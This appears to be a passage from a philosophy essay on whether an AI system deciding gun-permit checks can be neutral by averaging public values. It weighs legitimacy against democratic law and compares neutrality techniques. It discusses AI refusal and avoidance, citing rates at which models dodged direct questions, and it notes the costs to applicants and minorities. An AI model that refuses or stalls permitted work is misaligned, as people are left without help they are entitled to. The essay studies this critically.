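This example allows a fair policy to have lopsided results, which might appeal to someone who favours averaging, but the town did not vote on which sport the field was for. If it had, and had marked out the field permanently for softball, the cricketers could not have used it even though their votes had counted equally. Taking the median of the gun-permit answers is more like that vote, because it gives people equal influence over the rule, whereas Patten wants the rule itself to accommodate them equally.

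A supporter of waiting periods might answer that the rule applies to everyone who buys a gun. Patten considers a similar defence of spending taxes on an expensive lacrosse ground, which is that anyone is free to take up lacrosse. He rejects it because people with other aims must still pay for someone else's, and so lose a fair opportunity to live by their own values.

Waiting periods may still be justified, since Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that can give way to others, and preventing deaths is an obvious candidate. He openly bases neutrality on the value of self-determination rather than on a neutral starting point, so Nagel's kind of objection has less force against it. He also doesn't extend neutral treatment to views that deny other people the same opportunity. A conviction that Roma families should not live where they choose would therefore have no claim to accommodation,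 although an average would include it at full weight.

### The comparison with democratic law

Defenders of averaging can concede that the result is not neutral and still say that someone has to decide. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* objects to critics who begin with extreme cases and conclude that neutrality is unworkable. It starts instead with an easy case, in which the United States government gives Jews and Christians equal freedom without deciding whether Jesus was divine. That is a fair reply to anyone who says neutrality is never possible, but it works only because the government can leave the religious question open, whereas a state that issues gun permits has to decide how long people wait for them.

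When a decision is unavoidable, the realistic alternatives to the public's average are other weights, such as the developer's, an expert's, or those implied by existing practice. None of these is obviously more neutral. The defender can add that people already live under laws they voted against, and can ask why, if the losing side would obey a waiting period that passed by 60 votes to 40, they should reject an exchange rate that came from the same count.

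Talat and colleagues argue that a model built on existing judgements amounts to "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities without letting people take part or argue back. The phrase is harsh, but the comparison between averaging and voting does weaken once one considers the participation and argument that surround a democratic vote.

Voters can remove the people who made a law, but people who answer a developer's survey cannot remove the developer, and some may not know what he will do with their answers. Responsibility also becomes hard to trace. Talat and colleagues observe that Delphi's creators presented it as the voice of the people, yet it was not the voice of any particular person, organisation or company. If an applicant thinks the permit rate is unjust, the developer could tell her that the public chose it, and the public could tell her that nobody asked them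 about her case. European data-protection law partly remedies this, where it applies, by giving people a right to challenge some automated decisions.

Rights limit what a majority can do to the people it outvotes, but an average has no such limits unless someone adds them. Baum and Slavkovik describe one place to add them, an *assessment* of which options are permissible that is separate from the *evaluation* of those options. Their example is a system deciding whether to remove a post that contains the "Napalm Girl" photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. Evaluation might give removal 3 points and leaving the post up 4, and assessment could then rule out one of them, whatever its score. Similarly, an average could supply the points while a list of rights ruled out certain options. The list would have to come from somewhere other than the average, and courts and constitutions have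 a standing to supply it that a software company lacks.

In principle, legislators deliberate before they vote. They hear from gun owners and bereaved families, and they can amend a bill, perhaps by exempting people who have a protective order against a stalker. People answering a survey that collects only a number can't propose that exemption. Deliberative polling would add some of this discussion, but only for the people who take part.

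A legislature can also repeal its own laws. The losing side may accept defeat because it hopes to win next time, though persistent minorities have little hope of this even in a democracy. A developer can retrain a model but has no duty to do so when opinion shifts, and copies of the old version may remain in use.

A legislature could fill most of these gaps. It could order the survey, write the formula into law, repeat the exercise every two years and let courts review the results. The permit rate would then have roughly the authority of any other law, but that authority would come from the legislature, which could equally have chosen 1,000 without asking anyone. Legislators would learn something valuable from the survey about what the public thinks, but they would still have to make the decision. A private developer who ran the same survey would get the same information but would not have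 the legislature's authority.

The value of a statistical life may be a closer precedent than a vote. Unelected officials calculate it from people's behaviour and apply it to everyone, but they do so under laws that a legislature can change, and they publish the figure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could withdraw its doubled value for children because it had stated that value openly.

### When the system has to act

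Suppose a state's permit office lets an AI system decide how thoroughly to check each applicant. Longer checks catch more dangerous buyers but make everyone else wait longer. Any length of check implies an exchange rate between those two effects, so the system can't avoid using one.

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality and judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control. The last column lists the shortcomings they see in each.

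| Technique | What the system does | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | gives no answer | usefulness, user's control |
| Avoidance | gives related information without answering | clarity, user's control |
| Reasonable pluralism | sets out all reasonable views | safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | labels a slanted answer as slanted | safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | treats all users and similar topics alike | user's control |
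| Reflective neutrality | mirrors the user's own leaning | safety, fairness |
| System transparency | comes with an account of its leanings | safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | exists alongside systems with other leanings | safety, clarity |

Applying the population's average to everyone resembles uniform neutrality, which has the fewest weak points in the table. But Fisher and colleagues note that a uniform system can give everyone the same biased answers.

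*Declining to answer* does little harm in a conversation about guns, because the user can ask someone else. It does more harm if, as Fisher and colleagues warn, the refusal keeps members of a minority from learning their rights. In the permit office, an application that the system declines to assess is either delayed in a queue or sent to an official, who decides it by their own weighting of the competing values. Leaving the decision to an official may still be an improvement, since the applicant can appeal to the official's superiors, and Talat and colleagues prefer systems that help people decide over systems that decide for them. But the work is slower, and it is less consistent because two officials may treat identical applicants differently.

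*Presenting several views* is useful to the legislators who write the permit law, but the office can't work out from a list of views how long to spend on a check. Presenting several views can also make settled matters look disputed. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer, though another developer might choose differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 took a side on 20.8% of the political questions where the researchers wanted several views.

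*Applying each user's own rates* suits a navigation app that trades a commuter's money against her time. In the permit office, the user is the applicant, who would often choose the shortest check even though other people bear the risk. Even in conversation, a model that mirrors its users may reinforce their existing views.

A developer could also *limit the average to uncontested matters*. This resembles one of Patten's strategies for a neutral state, which is to provide things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service. Someone still has to decide what is contested, and the boundary is hard to maintain because agreed rates imply others. Suppose everyone accepts that an hour is worth \$20 and that preventing a death is worth \$14.2 million, the US Department of Transportation's current figure. Together these imply

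$$\frac{\$14{,}200{,}000}{\$20} = 710{,}000 \text{ hours per death prevented}$$

If a check delays each applicant by one hour, the system now has a rate of 710,000 people delayed per death prevented, although nobody asked the public about guns. At that rate it would approve bills A and B and reject bill C. An opponent of waiting periods would say the system had counted the lost time and ignored the lost freedom. The developer could forbid the system to combine the two rates, but then the office would fall back on whatever length of check it already uses. That length implies its own exchange rate, which the developer has not examined.

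*Disclosing the rates* can accompany any of the other approaches. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that describes a system's leanings and their likely sources. They also cite evidence that a biased model can influence people who know about its bias, and disclosure alone does not change any decision. But it lets opponents contest the rates. An applicant who learns that the office would delay up to 63,100 people to prevent one death can ask why it used the geometric mean, and a legislator can propose another figure. Campaigners can also use the rates to tell supporters how to answer the next survey. This danger is small with the median and larger with either mean.
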